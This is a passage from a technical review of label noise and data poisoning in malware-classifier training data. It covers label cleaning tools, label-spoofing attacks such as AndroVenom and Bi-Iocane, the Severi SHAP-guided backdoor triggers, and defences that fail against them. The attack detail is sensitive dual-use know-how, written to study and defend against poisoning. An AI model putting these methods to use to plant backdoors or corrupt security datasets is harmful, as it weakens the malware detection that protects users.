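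A year later, MalWhiteout built on confident learning. Wang and colleagues had noticed that different classifiers wrongly flag different apps as mislabelled. In a trial with 10% of labels flipped, 98% of the apps that two classifiers both flagged were mislabelled, compared with 34% of those that only one flagged. MalWhiteout therefore combines the predictions of three classifiers before looking for errors. It then compares apps from the same developer. If more than two-thirds of them have the same label, it treats the other labels as mistakes.

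Wang and colleagues tested MalWhiteout on 5,794 malicious apps, taken from an older hand-checked collection and from security companies' reports, and 5,800 apps that no engine had flagged in three scans. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, MalWhiteout found 1,130 of the 1,160 errors and wrongly reported 42 correct labels as errors. With 30% flipped, it still found 90% of the errors, and 92% of the labels it reported were wrong. It did better than the method of Xu and colleagues and ran at least 70 times faster.

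Real labelling errors were harder to find. Wang and colleagues relabelled the same apps by counting VirusTotal detections. With a threshold of five engines, they mislabelled 50 malicious apps as benign, and MalWhiteout found 46 of them. With a threshold of 20, they mislabelled 643, and it found about 65%. MalWhiteout flips the label of every app it flags, so wrongly flagged apps became new errors, but the total number of errors still fell by at least half.

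These real errors all go one way, from malicious to benign, and they fall on malware that few engines recognise. In *Mitigating emergent malware label noise in DNN-based Android malware detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that MalWhiteout copes with random errors but does worse on newly emerging malware that VirusTotal's engines have missed. Their tool, MalCleanse, first adjusts MalWhiteout's probabilities for uncertainty, then searches for anomalous apps without relying on the labels. They report a significant reduction in this kind of error. That makes sense, since a classifier trained on last year's malware has no particular basis for flagging a benign label on new malware as wrong.

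Zhang and colleagues tested their running-average method on a harder task, identifying which family a piece of Android malware belongs to. Antivirus engines often name the wrong family when the code is obfuscated. With 30% of the samples obfuscated, the method's accuracy was 87% overall and 78% on rare families. With 70% obfuscated, its overall accuracy was 72%, which beat earlier methods but is probably too low to rely on.

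Another approach is to wait for labels to settle before using them. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) designed a classifier that learns continually and rehearses old samples so that it doesn't forget them. It keeps new samples out of the rehearsal set for a fixed time. They tested the delay on Windows and Android data with 10% to 80% of labels wrong and report more stable learning. The 30-day wait in EMBER2024 serves the same purpose. Waiting helps only if the engines eventually correct their labels, and the classifier has fewer recent samples to rehearse in the meantime.

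### Honest errors hide deliberate ones

Malware datasets contain many wrong labels even when nobody is attacking them. Xu and colleagues downloaded VirusTotal reports for 50,000 apps in 2016 and again in 2018, and found that the labels of 5,310, over 10%, had changed. Wang and colleagues followed 876,000 Google Play apps that at least one engine had flagged. By August 2021, 34% of these had no detections. Some of the changes may be mistakes, but in each case at least one of the two labels was wrong.

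Suppose a training set has 300,000 files labelled benign, of which 6,000 are malware that the engines missed. An attacker adds 600 more mislabelled malware files. A check that finds 90% of all wrong labels will return 5,400 accidental errors and 540 deliberate ones, plus any false alarms. The score can't distinguish the two kinds because it measures how badly a label fits, not how the label came about. The total number of errors doesn't reveal the attack either. It would also rise by about 600 if the engines performed slightly worse and missed malware made up 2.2% of the benign-labelled files instead of 2%.

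Amalapuram and colleagues cite a rate of about 80 samples a day for one analyst. At that rate, checking these 5,940 files by hand would take one person about 74 working days. Running the files in a sandbox could settle some of the labels sooner.

A defender who only wants correct labels doesn't need to know who caused the errors. Relabelling all 5,940 files would undo 90% of the poisoning along with the accidental errors. But accidental errors are concentrated in new malware that few engines detect. Malware altered to look benign would probably fall into the same group, and MalWhiteout also does worst there.

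### The rate of errors and their structure

Honest labelling errors can cluster, so a cluster of wrong labels is not necessarily a sign of poisoning. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 pieces of Android malware from 187 families, took the family names from experts' technical reports, and compared them with the output of two tools that combine antivirus verdicts. Among the samples for which both tools named a family, 25% received the same wrong name from both. The tools repeatedly confuse related families in particular, such as the banking trojan Godfather and its ancestor Cerberus.

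Bai and colleagues also tested whether the harm comes from the number of labelling errors or from their pattern. When Kaspersky's engine named a malware family, it disagreed with the experts 55% of the time. They trained a classifier on all the samples for which the engine had named a family, using four sets of labels. With the experts' labels, the classifier identified families with 96.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 81.4% when they replaced 55% of those labels with randomly chosen families, and to 54.2% when the replacements followed the engine's usual pattern of errors. With the engine's actual labels, it was 44.5%.

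The pattern of the errors matters a great deal. Random errors are spread across dozens of families, so the right name can remain the most common one for a given kind of malware, while systematic errors can make a wrong name more common. For another source of labels, which disagreed with the experts 37% of the time, the gap was smaller, at 88.1% with random errors and 84.6% with systematic ones.

Part of the damage from the real labels comes from naming, because the classifier still grouped related samples fairly well but under names that the experts don't use. The experiment also covers only malware families. When files are labelled malicious or benign, each has only one possible wrong label, so the pattern lies in which files are mislabelled. The results of Košťál and Jureček suggest that this pattern matters, since 0.5% of wrong labels, placed on similar files, was enough to hide most of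 the altered malware.

### Three detectors that disagree

If one check wrongly flags too many files, a defender might run several and trust only the flags on which they agree. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, tried this on 870,514 apps. The labels record whether an app had disappeared from the store, not whether it was malware. They are unreliable evidence of wrongdoing because a developer may withdraw a harmless app, and a spam app may not have been caught yet.

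A nearest-neighbour check with k = 5 flagged 232,125 apps. A second check, which compared labels with out-of-sample predictions, flagged 264,694. The third, Isolation Forest, which detects apps that are unusual among those with the same label, flagged 43,527. Of the whole dataset, 45% was flagged by at least one check, but only 7,598 apps (under 1%) were flagged by all three.

Even that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Isolation Forest seems to have added little to it. The nearest-neighbour and prediction checks agreed on 129,284 apps. Isolation Forest flags the most unusual 5% of all apps by design, so it would have flagged about 6,500 of these by chance, and unusual apps often have correct labels.

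Leaving the flagged apps out of the training data never improved the model. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen removed app above a randomly chosen surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.793 with all the data, practically the same without the 7,598 apps, and 0.770 without those that the prediction check had flagged. The detectors did find apps whose labels run opposite to the general pattern, since a model trained only on apps that all three had flagged scored 0.25, far worse than guessing.

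The model here was mediocre even before cleaning, and a mediocre model's predictions will differ from many correct labels. Malware classifiers usually separate their classes much better, so the checks should wrongly flag fewer files there. But a defender can't assume that deleting every flagged file is harmless.

### When an attacker chooses the flips

An attacker who can set labels can choose which ones to flip. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examined an attack that plants a backdoor by changing selected labels, without altering any training sample. They tested it only on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and not on malware. Flipping 1,500 of the 50,000 labels (3%) made the model classify a photo of a truck as a deer 99.7% of the time when a particular pattern appeared on it. The same attack caused dogs to be classified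 as cats 94.7% of the time.

The nearest-neighbour check's ability to find flipped labels depended on which model supplied its features. Dey and Islam scored the check by the chance that it rates a photo with a flipped label as more suspicious than a clean one. On the dog-to-cat attack, it scored 0.546, barely above guesswork, using features from the poisoned model, which had shifted to fit the wrong labels. Using features from a public image model that had not been trained on those labels, it scored 0.967.

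Training loss, which also comes from the poisoned model, did poorly too. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the dog-to-cat attack, a defender using it would have had to delete 29,393 clean photos, well over half the dataset.

A malware defender could apply the lesson by measuring distances with EMBER's 2,351 features, which come from fixed rules and don't depend on labels, rather than with the inner layers of a neural network trained on the suspect data. But EMBER's features may not separate malware from goodware as cleanly as Dey and Islam's public image model groups similar animals.

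For each check, they also deleted the 2,728 most suspicious photos, retrained the model and measured how much of the dog-to-cat attack survived. Another check compared each photo with the average of every class.

| Check, using the public model's features | Detection score | Attack success rate after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6 |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3 |
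| Class averages | 0.951 | 25.7 |

The check with the lowest detection score gave the best protection. The score covers the whole ranking, including tens of thousands of photos that nobody would delete, while protection depends on the few thousand ranked highest. Many papers on cleaning malware labels report how many errors a method finds. A defender facing a deliberate attack also needs to know whether the attack still works after retraining.

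The order changed again when the attacker knew which check the defender would run and picked flips that would score as normal. The class-average check then found only 1.4% of the flips, while the nearest-neighbour check found 58.5%. Hiding made the attack much weaker, because few of the flips that escape notice also help the backdoor. When the attacker hid from one check or the other, the attack success rate after cleaning was 14% to 24%, and cleaning accounted for only four or five percentage points of the reduction. Dey and Islam's attacker could choose which labels to flip but didn't redesign the whole attack around the check, so a more determined attacker might do better.

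## Files altered so that antivirus engines mislabel them

Someone who can only upload files to VirusTotal can't set the stored labels directly, as the attackers in the experiments on flipped labels could, but may be able to alter a file so that the antivirus engines mislabel it. This is called label spoofing, and two research teams have built systems that do it. AndroVenom makes harmless Android apps look like malware to the engines, and Bi-Iocane alters Windows programs so that the engines label harmless ones as malware or malicious ones as harmless.

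### Why a small change can flip a label

Antivirus engines and malware classifiers often rely on different properties of a file. Many engines still use signatures, short patterns taken from known malware, and a single match can be enough for an engine to label a file malicious. A classifier that uses EMBER's features bases its prediction on 2,351 numbers that describe the whole file.

Suppose somebody alters calendar.exe, the harmless calendar program, by adding a short pattern that engines associate with malware. Several engines may now flag it. But it still imports the same functions and has nearly the same mix of bytes, so its features barely change, and the classifier receives an ordinary calendar program labelled as malware. Conversely, a small change to a piece of malware may remove the pattern that the engines recognise, while its features still look like malware. Yang and colleagues,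 who built Bi-Iocane, plotted the features of 30 pieces of malware before and after such changes, and the two groups largely overlapped.

Label spoofing combines parts of label flipping and feature injection. The attacker changes a file's contents, as in feature injection, and the file gets the wrong label, as in label flipping. Unlike a backdoor, label spoofing has no trigger, and the attacker wants the classifier to ignore the added property rather than rely on it. The classifier then learns that programs resembling calendar.exe are malware and blocks the original, which the attacker never touched.

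Unlike the doctored programs in the 2015 allegations against Kaspersky Lab, a spoofed calendar.exe does nothing harmful, so its malware label is wrong.

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), a later version of their backdoor paper, Severi, Meyer and colleagues wrote that labels from several independent engines would be "impossible for an attacker to control". AndroVenom tested that assumption.

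### AndroVenom: harmless apps labelled as malware

*Trust Under Siege*, which describes AndroVenom, first appeared in March 2025 and was published in a journal a year later. The team added a small piece of known malicious material to each of 20,284 harmless Android apps. The material did not change what the apps did, and it sat in a part of the app that three widely used feature extractors, Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan, do not read. Half of the apps grew by less than about 1.4%.

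The team uploaded 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. The team also submitted all 20,284 apps after repackaging them without the added material, and no engine flagged any of these. This control matters because repackaging breaks an app's original digital signature, which might have looked suspicious by itself. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 altered apps at the team's request.

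A file with 13 detections counts as malware under the four-engine threshold of *MH-1M*, and under the five-engine rule of EMBER2024 if at least five of the engines are unrelated. The original EMBER rule, which requires more than 40 detections, would have excluded it. AVClass, which infers a malware family from antivirus verdicts, consistently assigned the apps to the family of the added material, so an attacker could choose a false family name as well as a false label.

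To avoid polluting public data any further, the team simulated the rest of the attack. They used 40,000 apps, half of them malware, and trained classifiers on 80% of these after labeling randomly chosen harmless apps as malware. The feature extractors did not pick up the added material, so the apps' features stayed the same. The table gives the overall poisoning rates and the share of malware that each classifier detected when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps.

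| Features and classifier | No poison | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 92.4 | 91.4 | 74.6 | 57.3 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 96.5 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3 | 88.3 | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| MalScan, random forest | 88.4 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 81.6 |

*Trust Under Siege* states in its summary that poisoning 1% of the samples is enough to disable various classifiers. That claim seems too strong, because no classifier in the table lost more than two points at 1%. The neural network did lose about 12 points when the team allowed only 0.1% of goodware to be wrongly flagged, but its results at that setting varied by about as much between runs. At 10%, the attack ruined two of the five classifiers, but it would have required 3,287 altered apps, and the company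 would have seen the damage in its tests.

Targeting a single app took far less poisoned data. The team added variants of TikTok, labelled as malware, to the training set. With only five variants, 0.015% of the training data, four of the five classifiers flagged the real TikTok in all ten repetitions, and the neural network did so in eight. These results again allow 1% of goodware to be wrongly flagged. When only 0.1% was allowed, the support vector machine never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants, and the boosted trees needed 100 variants to flag it in eight of ten repetitions. The classifiers' accuracy on other apps hardly changed.

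TikTok was the only target, and its variants existed only as rows of numbers, so no antivirus engine scanned them. For the Drebin classifiers, the team made each variant by adding one feature to TikTok's features. The uploads to VirusTotal showed that engines will mislabel altered apps, and the TikTok test showed that a few mislabelled near-copies can mislead a classifier, but the team did not test both steps on the same target.

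Yang and colleagues point out another limit: AndroVenom relies on feature extractors skipping part of the app. A classifier that read that part might detect the added material. AndroVenom also works in only one direction, so it can't hide malware.

### Bi-Iocane: errors in both directions

Yang and colleagues published Bi-Iocane in September 2026. They ran 13 antivirus engines on their own machines and tried to reverse each engine's verdicts with small changes to Windows files. Altered malware got a benign verdict 91% of the time on average across the 13 engines, and the changes affected well under a thousandth of the file. They also made ten of the engines label harmless programs as malicious, with an average success rate of 86% on those ten.

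They then picked 30 pieces of malware and 30 harmless programs as targets. For each target, they combined the changes for different engines in one file and produced up to 100 slightly different copies. They added the copies to a training set of about 169,000 Windows files and retrained eight classifiers. The classifiers used six kinds of features: summary statistics like EMBER's, raw bytes, the file's structure, sequences of instructions, graphs of the program, and images made from its bytes. Before the poisoning, all eight classified every target correctly.

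A copy counted as benign only if all 13 engines cleared it. An attacker therefore had to get malware past every engine, but needed only one malicious verdict to keep a harmless program from counting as benign. Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment with labels from Microsoft Defender alone.

| Copies per target | Poisoning rate per target (%) | Overall poisoning rate (%) | Attack success, Defender's labels (%) | Attack success, 13-engine labels (%) |
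|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.220 | 64.58 | 56.25 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.404 | 79.79 | 70.42 |
| 25 | 0.015 | 0.955 | 90.63 | 82.08 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 1.874 | 94.79 | 83.33 |
| 100 | 0.060 | 3.711 | 97.92 | 92.08 |

The success rates are averages over the eight classifiers and all 60 targets. The classifiers behind the 92.08% figure learned from data in which 0.06% of files were poisoned for each target, or about one file in 27 overall. An attacker with a single target would need to poison fewer files. Yang and colleagues also poisoned the data for only one program at a time, once for the WannaCry ransomware and once for a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. In both cases, all eight classifiers misclassified the program at the highest poisoning rate, which was 0.06% of the whole training set.

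With labels from 13 engines, 97% of the attempts to hide malware succeeded, compared with 87.5% of the attempts to discredit goodware. Yang and colleagues think that adding patterns for several engines at once made the altered goodware less similar to the originals, so the poisons had less effect on the classifiers' predictions for the originals.

Performance on clean files was not a useful sign of poisoning. The average F1 score was 97.43% without poison and fell by at most 0.15 percentage points with it.

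### What VirusTotal's engines did

The 13 engines were only a stand-in for VirusTotal, which has more than 70. Yang and colleagues also submitted 30 harmless programs and 30 pieces of malware to VirusTotal, each before and after alteration.

The harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.90, far above the thresholds most researchers use, so a dataset builder would probably label them as malware. An attacker can therefore get goodware falsely flagged on the real service, as AndroVenom had already found for Android.

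Altering the malware reduced its average number of detections from 52.40 to 29.43, but a benign label usually requires none or very few. Under the EMBER2024 rule, a file with 29 detections would almost certainly keep its correct malware label. The original EMBER rule would have dropped it from the dataset, along with the goodware that engines wrongly flagged. Yang and colleagues used the same malware as targets in their poisoning experiment. With labels from VirusTotal instead of the 13 engines, most or all of the poisons meant to hide it would have entered the training set correctly labeled as malware.

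Yang and colleagues estimate that the changes needed to mislead about 70 engines would still affect less than a thousandth of the file. They call this a rough estimate and accept that it doesn't prove malware can evade every engine. It assumes that the remaining engines are as easy to mislead as the 13 they could run and query freely. So far, those 13 are the only engines from which they have completely hidden malware.

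### Six defences

Yang and colleagues tried six defences against the attack with 100 copies per target. Five of them rank the training files by how suspicious they look and delete the worst 5% of each class:

- Spectral signatures looks for poisons that pull a class's features in a common direction.
- Sphere and slab filtering measures how far a file lies from the centre of its class.
- Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between features.
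- Loss-based filtering uses how quickly or how well the model learns each file's label.
- SCAn tests whether a class seems to be a mixture of two groups.

The sixth, Deep Partition Aggregation, deletes nothing and combines the votes of several classifiers.

| Defence | Attack success, 13-engine labels (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.08 |
| Spectral signatures | 86.67 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 86.38 |
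| Sphere and slab filtering | 86.19 |
| SCAn | 84.29 |
| Beatrix | 83.10 |
| Loss-based filtering | 82.14 |

These are the averages Yang and colleagues report. Averaging their results for the eight classifiers gives slightly different figures, from 82.9% to 87.1%, but supports the same conclusion. Without any defence, the attack's success rate was about 82% with 25 copies per target and 83% with 50. With the best defence, it was 82.14%, so the defence helped about as much as removing three-quarters of the copies.

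A few combinations did better, such as loss-based filtering with one of the picture-based classifiers, which cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 55%. In other cases the attack succeeded more often after the defence than before. Its success rate against one raw-byte classifier rose from 86.67% to 95% with Deep Partition Aggregation. With 60 targets, each one changes the success rate by 1.67 percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

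The filter could delete more files than there were poisons, so the deletion limit doesn't explain its failure. The training set had about 84,400 clean files in each class. With 30 targets per class and 100 copies of each, there were roughly 3,000 poisons labelled benign and 3,000 labelled malicious. Deleting 5% of a class meant deleting nearly 4,400 files. The reported overall poisoning rate implies slightly more poisons, about 3,250 per class, but a filter that ranked the files perfectly would still have removed them all with over 1,000 deletions to spare.

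So the filters ranked too many clean files above the poisons. Yang and colleagues say this is because these methods rely on poisoned files standing out, through odd features, unusual loss or a shared trigger, whereas the altered files are valid programs that look normal to the classifier. They report the attack's success after filtering but not how many poisons each filter removed, so it is unclear whether a filter missed most of the copies or caught many but left enough for the attack to work. Since five copies per target worked more than half the time, a filter could remove 95 of 100 copies and still fail to protect many targets.

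Deep Partition Aggregation failed for a different reason. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed it to give a mathematical guarantee. The defender splits the training set into k parts, using a hash function to decide which part each sample belongs to, and trains a separate classifier on each. The classifiers then vote. An inserted sample lands in one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe against

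(n₁ − n₂) / 2

inserted samples, rounded down. (A tie-breaking rule can reduce this slightly.)

Yang and colleagues used five parts. Even if all five classifiers agree, the guarantee covers only two inserted files, since (5 − 0) / 2 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2. The attack inserted about 100 files per target. A hash function would spread these fairly evenly, so each part would get about 20 of them and a fifth of the clean data. All five classifiers would then be poisoned at about the same rate as a single classifier trained on all the data.

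More parts would not solve this. To guarantee a result against 100 inserted files, the defender would need about 200 parts, each with fewer than 900 files. The defender must also count poisons meant for other targets, and covering all 6,000 would take about 12,000 parts with some 15 files each, too few to train a useful malware classifier. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the results for half of their test photographs against only nine insertions. They also have a stronger version for attackers who change only labels, but it doesn't apply to label spoofing because it assumes that the samples themselves are trustworthy.

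Assigning similar files to the same part might make the method more effective, because most copies of a target would then influence one vote instead of five. Levine and Feizi's proof allows any hash function that depends only on the sample itself, so the guarantee would still hold, but Yang and colleagues did not try grouping files this way.

### Near-copies that vouch for one another

AndroVenom tested one defence, a nearest-neighbour check, against 100 variants of TikTok. The check deletes a file if its label differs from the most common label among the files most similar to it. With 1% of goodware wrongly flagged, the attack's success rate after the check was still at least 90% against every classifier. Against the neural network, it rose from 70% to 100%.

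At 0.1%, the check with 11 neighbours stopped the attack on three of the five classifiers, but it also sharply reduced malware detection. The random forest using MaMaDroid's features went from detecting 55.5% of malware to 9.2%, and the one using MalScan's features went from 62.6% to 12.7%. Classifiers that flag so little malware will rarely flag TikTok either, so stopping the attack this way is hardly a successful defence.

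The check probably failed because most of a variant's 11 nearest neighbours were other variants with the same wrong label. Each Drebin variant has one extra feature, so any two of them differ in only two features. Any group of near-identical files that share a wrong label can escape the check in this way. Nobody examined which neighbours the check found, but *Trust Under Siege* also gives this as a possible explanation.

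More neighbours might have worked better. Peri, Gupta and colleagues proposed this version of the check in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). They recommend using more than twice as many neighbours as there are poisons, so that correctly labelled samples can outvote the poisons. For 100 variants that means more than 200 neighbours, but the AndroVenom team tried no more than 15. In one experiment on photographs, Peri and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours and found 799 of 800 poisons, while deleting only 0.6% of the clean images.

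This check is less suited to malware than to photographs of ten kinds of object. The families in the AndroVenom dataset had only 100 to 114 samples each. With 201 neighbours, a correctly labelled sample from a family of 100 has at most 99 neighbours from its own family. If the other 102 are harmless apps, the check will delete the sample because they outnumber its own family.

An attacker can also make more copies. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which tested an attack on image classifiers, found that the poisons mostly passed the check when they outnumbered the samples in the target's true class. A malware dataset contains many thousands of harmless programs, but only a few may closely resemble a particular calendar program. A check based on nearby files probably depends more on those few than on the size of the whole class.

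### Proposed remedies

Yang and colleagues suggest recording where each training file came from, limiting near-duplicates, and examining files with doubtful labels more closely, for example by running them in a sandbox. They also list repeated scans over time among the safeguards that companies may use. They tested none of these measures against Bi-Iocane and leave that to future work.

Recording a file's origin would let a company trust its own vetted files more than public uploads. If it obtained calendar.exe directly from the developer, it could give that copy more weight than 100 flagged variants from VirusTotal. *Trust Under Siege* suggests that antivirus companies could keep lists of legitimate digital signatures, since altering an app invalidates its developer's signature. This wouldn't help unsigned programs or those from developers the companies don't already know.

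Limits on near-duplicates look more promising, because both attacks on chosen targets use several copies of each target. Joyce and colleagues applied such a limit in EMBER2024, comparing files by fuzzy hash, a short code that stays similar when a file changes slightly. They took their cut-off from an evaluation in which it wrongly matched unrelated files only about 0.002% of the time. Bi-Iocane's copies differ so little that this rule would probably catch most of them.

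But the rule compares files only within a week, and the training set covers 52 weeks. In principle one copy per week could get in, although random selection would keep most of them out. The limit on copies would have to be strict, because Bi-Iocane had a 56% success rate with five copies per target. The rule would also discard the genuine calendar.exe as a near-duplicate if a mislabelled copy were drawn first. A better rule might hold back any group of near-identical files with conflicting labels until someone has checked it. *Trust Under Siege* lists this kind of clustering as future work.

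Rescanning is better suited to exposing hidden malware than to correcting goodware mislabeled as malicious. EMBER2024 includes a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that no engine detected at first but at least five unrelated engines detected a month or more later. If an attacker managed to get malware past every engine, later scans might correct its label in the same way.

False malicious labels may last longer than false benign ones. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) found that verdicts tended to change from benign to malicious. The researchers rescanned only files with fewer than ten detections, because a file with more was unlikely to drop below their threshold of four. AndroVenom's altered apps averaged 13 detections and Bi-Iocane's altered goodware nearly 26, so most of them would never have been rescanned under that rule. Joyce and colleagues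 likewise ensured a later scan only for files they suspected were benign. Even if a defender rescanned the altered goodware, the engines might well flag it again, because it would still contain the pattern they react to.

Rescanning also takes time. *Maat* noted in 2020 that VirusTotal did not rescan its stored files automatically, and that daily limits on academic accounts made large datasets slow to rescan.

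A sandbox could expose false malware labels more directly. If calendar.exe has 26 detections but only opens a calendar when it runs, the malware label is doubtful. Nobody can run every file for long enough to be sure, so Yang and colleagues would reserve such checks for files on which engines disagree, files near the labelling threshold and files whose labels suddenly change. A new upload with 26 detections is well above most thresholds and has no earlier label, so it would qualify only because most engines don't flag it, which might also be true of much ordinary malware. Bi-Iocane's copies are meant for training, so they don't have to work as programs, and a file that crashes on opening gives the sandbox almost no behaviour to record.

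## A hidden trigger in correctly labelled benign files

Severi and colleagues designed a backdoor that works even if antivirus engines label every file correctly, whereas label spoofing needs the engines to make mistakes. In their attack, harmless programs carry a trigger that the attacker later adds to malware. They posted the work as a preprint in 2020 and published the final version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021.

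The poisoned files are correctly labelled, so any trace of the poisoning is in their features. A trigger is a set of features, each given a chosen value, such as a particular timestamp and a particular file size. Severi and colleagues limited their attacker to values that already occurred in benign training files, so no single value would look impossible.

### Why the model learns the trigger

Suppose 20 files in a training set of 600,000 have the version number 9000, and ten of them are malicious, so the number doesn't indicate whether a file is malware. An attacker then gives the number to 6,000 other benign programs. Of the 6,020 files that now have it, 6,010 are benign, or 99.8%. A decision tree that splits the files on this number gets a large, almost entirely benign group, which is the kind of split the learning algorithm searches for. Malware with the number 9000 ends up in the same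 group.

A common value would have worked much less well. If 200,000 files had already had that value, half of them malicious, the poisoned files would have raised the benign share of those files only from 50% to 51.5%.

According to Severi and colleagues, the poisons form a dense group in the features that the trigger covers, and the model shifts its decision boundary (the border between what it classifies as malware and as goodware) to fit them. The poisons have the most influence where there are few other files or where the model is unsure. But malware with the trigger still has its other features, more than 2,300 in EMBER, and many may indicate malware. The trigger therefore has to use features that the model weights heavily.

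### How SHAP ranks the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction for a particular file. *Poisoning static malware classification*, a set of Northeastern University lecture slides on the attack, outlines the calculation. For every possible group of other features, SHAP compares the model's output with and without the feature of interest. The feature's SHAP value is the weighted average of these differences.

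A model with only two features, timestamp and file size, shows how this works. Its output is a score that is positive for malware and negative for goodware. Suppose that one file gets these scores:

| Features the model can use | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| File size only | +1 |
| Timestamp only | −1 |
| Both | −2 |

Adding the timestamp first changes the score by −1, and adding it after the file size changes the score by −3, so its SHAP value is the average, −2. Adding the file size first changes the score by +1, and adding it after the timestamp changes the score by −1, so its SHAP value is 0. The two values add up to the file's score of −2, which the logistic formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts into a 12% probability that the file is malicious.

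Adding up a feature's SHAP values for all files shows how the feature behaves across the whole dataset. A large negative sum means that the feature generally points to goodware. The sum of the absolute values measures how much the feature matters in either direction. A feature that points to malware in some files and to goodware in others can have a large absolute sum but a signed sum near zero.

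Defenders can run the same calculation. Severi and colleagues assumed that a defender would know the attacker prefers important features, and this mattered a great deal for detection.

### Independent and Combined triggers

The two Independent strategies pick the features with the most overall influence and then choose a value for each one separately. One strategy uses the rarest values. The other uses fairly common values that hardly point to either class, which this section calls neutral values. Because the values are chosen separately, no real program has the resulting combination. Severi and colleagues found that the trigger no longer matched any existing file once it included three or four features.

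The Combined strategy builds a trigger that resembles ordinary goodware. It starts with a feature and a common value that both point to goodware, keeps only the files with that value, and uses those files to choose the next feature and value, so each addition is consistent with the earlier ones. Hundreds or thousands of existing files can contain the complete trigger, even when it has 32 features.

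Few other files contain the values used in an Independent trigger, so the model learns it more easily, but the poisoned files also stand out. Poisoned files with a Combined trigger blend in with real programs that have the same values.

### Success when the attacker can change any feature

In the main experiment, Severi and colleagues changed rows of EMBER features without altering any files. They put the trigger into 6,000 benign rows, 1% of the training set, and trained LightGBM on the result. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five runs and counting only malware that the clean model had detected.

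| Features in the trigger | Independent, rare values (%) | Independent, neutral values (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1 | 59.7 | 45.7 |
| 8 | 85.1 | 97.2 | 76.3 |
| 16 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Using eight of the 2,351 features as the trigger, the best attack got over 97% of triggered malware past the classifier. A trigger with more features can make up for fewer poisoned files. With 16 features and only 1,500 poisoned files, 0.25% of the training set, all three strategies still succeeded more than 95% of the time. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

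A neural network trained on the same data was harder to attack. The Combined strategy needed 32 features to reach a success rate of about 95%. With the Independent strategies, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the success rate. For a 16-feature trigger of neutral values, it fell from 79% to 46% as the number of poisoned files rose from 3,000 to 12,000, for no obvious reason.

A clean neural network often misclassified almost all of the goodware poisoned with Independent triggers as malicious. A company that scored new files with last month's network might therefore notice thousands of benign files flagged as malicious. Combined poisons changed the clean network's accuracy on goodware by only about 0.3%.

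The attacker has to know which features the classifier uses, but doesn't need a copy of the company's model. A 16-feature trigger designed on the neural network cut LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82% at a 1% poisoning rate. Designing the trigger with only a fifth of the training data changed the result by about four points.

### Weaker results with real files

An attacker can set the numbers in a feature vector to any value, but changes to the program itself must not stop it working. Most of EMBER's features come from hash functions, and it is extremely difficult to alter a file so that a hashed feature takes a chosen value. Excluding these left 35 features. Some of those depend on one another, so Severi and colleagues settled on 17 that they could set in real Windows files, including the timestamp, the file size and several version numbers.

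With a 17-feature trigger and the same 6,000 poisoned files, the two Independent attacks on LightGBM succeeded 41% and 44% of the time, and the Combined attack only 17%. An eight-feature trigger had reached 97%, so the quality of the features evidently matters more than their number.

These figures come from the runs Severi and colleagues used to test defences. The attack did better in other runs. Using neutral values and SHAP values estimated only by querying the model, it succeeded 55% of the time, which they describe as slightly worse than an attacker with full access would achieve. They also report that doubling the poisons to 2% of the training set brought the limited attacker roughly level with the unlimited one at 1%. An attacker limited to the Combined strategy, a different model and a fifth of the data would do much worse, lowering accuracy on triggered malware by about 11% at a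 1% poisoning rate and 40% at 4%.

The attack also worked on other file types. With Combined triggers of 30 features, it succeeded 79% of the time against a PDF classifier at an overall poisoning rate of 1.5%, and 57% of the time against an Android classifier at 2%. The PDF dataset had only 10,000 files, and the results at low poisoning rates varied a lot.

### What happened in the sandbox

To test whether real files survive the change, Severi and colleagues picked 100 harmless programs and 100 pieces of malware at random. They tried to add two triggers to each, one designed for LightGBM and one for the neural network, and ran each resulting file in a sandbox for up to 120 seconds. The sandbox combined static and behavioural checks to decide whether a file was malicious.

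The LightGBM trigger could be added to 75 of the goodware files, and the sandbox classified all 75 as benign. More than 90% of the failed attempts to add it, for goodware and malware alike, involved files already larger than the size the trigger specifies. Two antivirus products, from ESET and Norton, didn't change their verdict on any of the altered goodware. VirusTotal uses far more engines, about 70, but the altered goodware contains nothing malicious to detect.

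The trigger consists of features such as a timestamp, which don't affect how a file behaves. Running the files therefore confirms that their labels are correct but doesn't reveal the tampering.

The results for malware were worse. The sandbox still judged malicious 61% of the files that successfully received the LightGBM trigger (47 of the original 100) and 66% of those that received the other trigger (44 of the original 100). Some of the rest may not have been broken, because the sandbox had also judged 7 of the 100 unaltered malware files benign. Two minutes in the sandbox may be too short for malware that waits before it acts.

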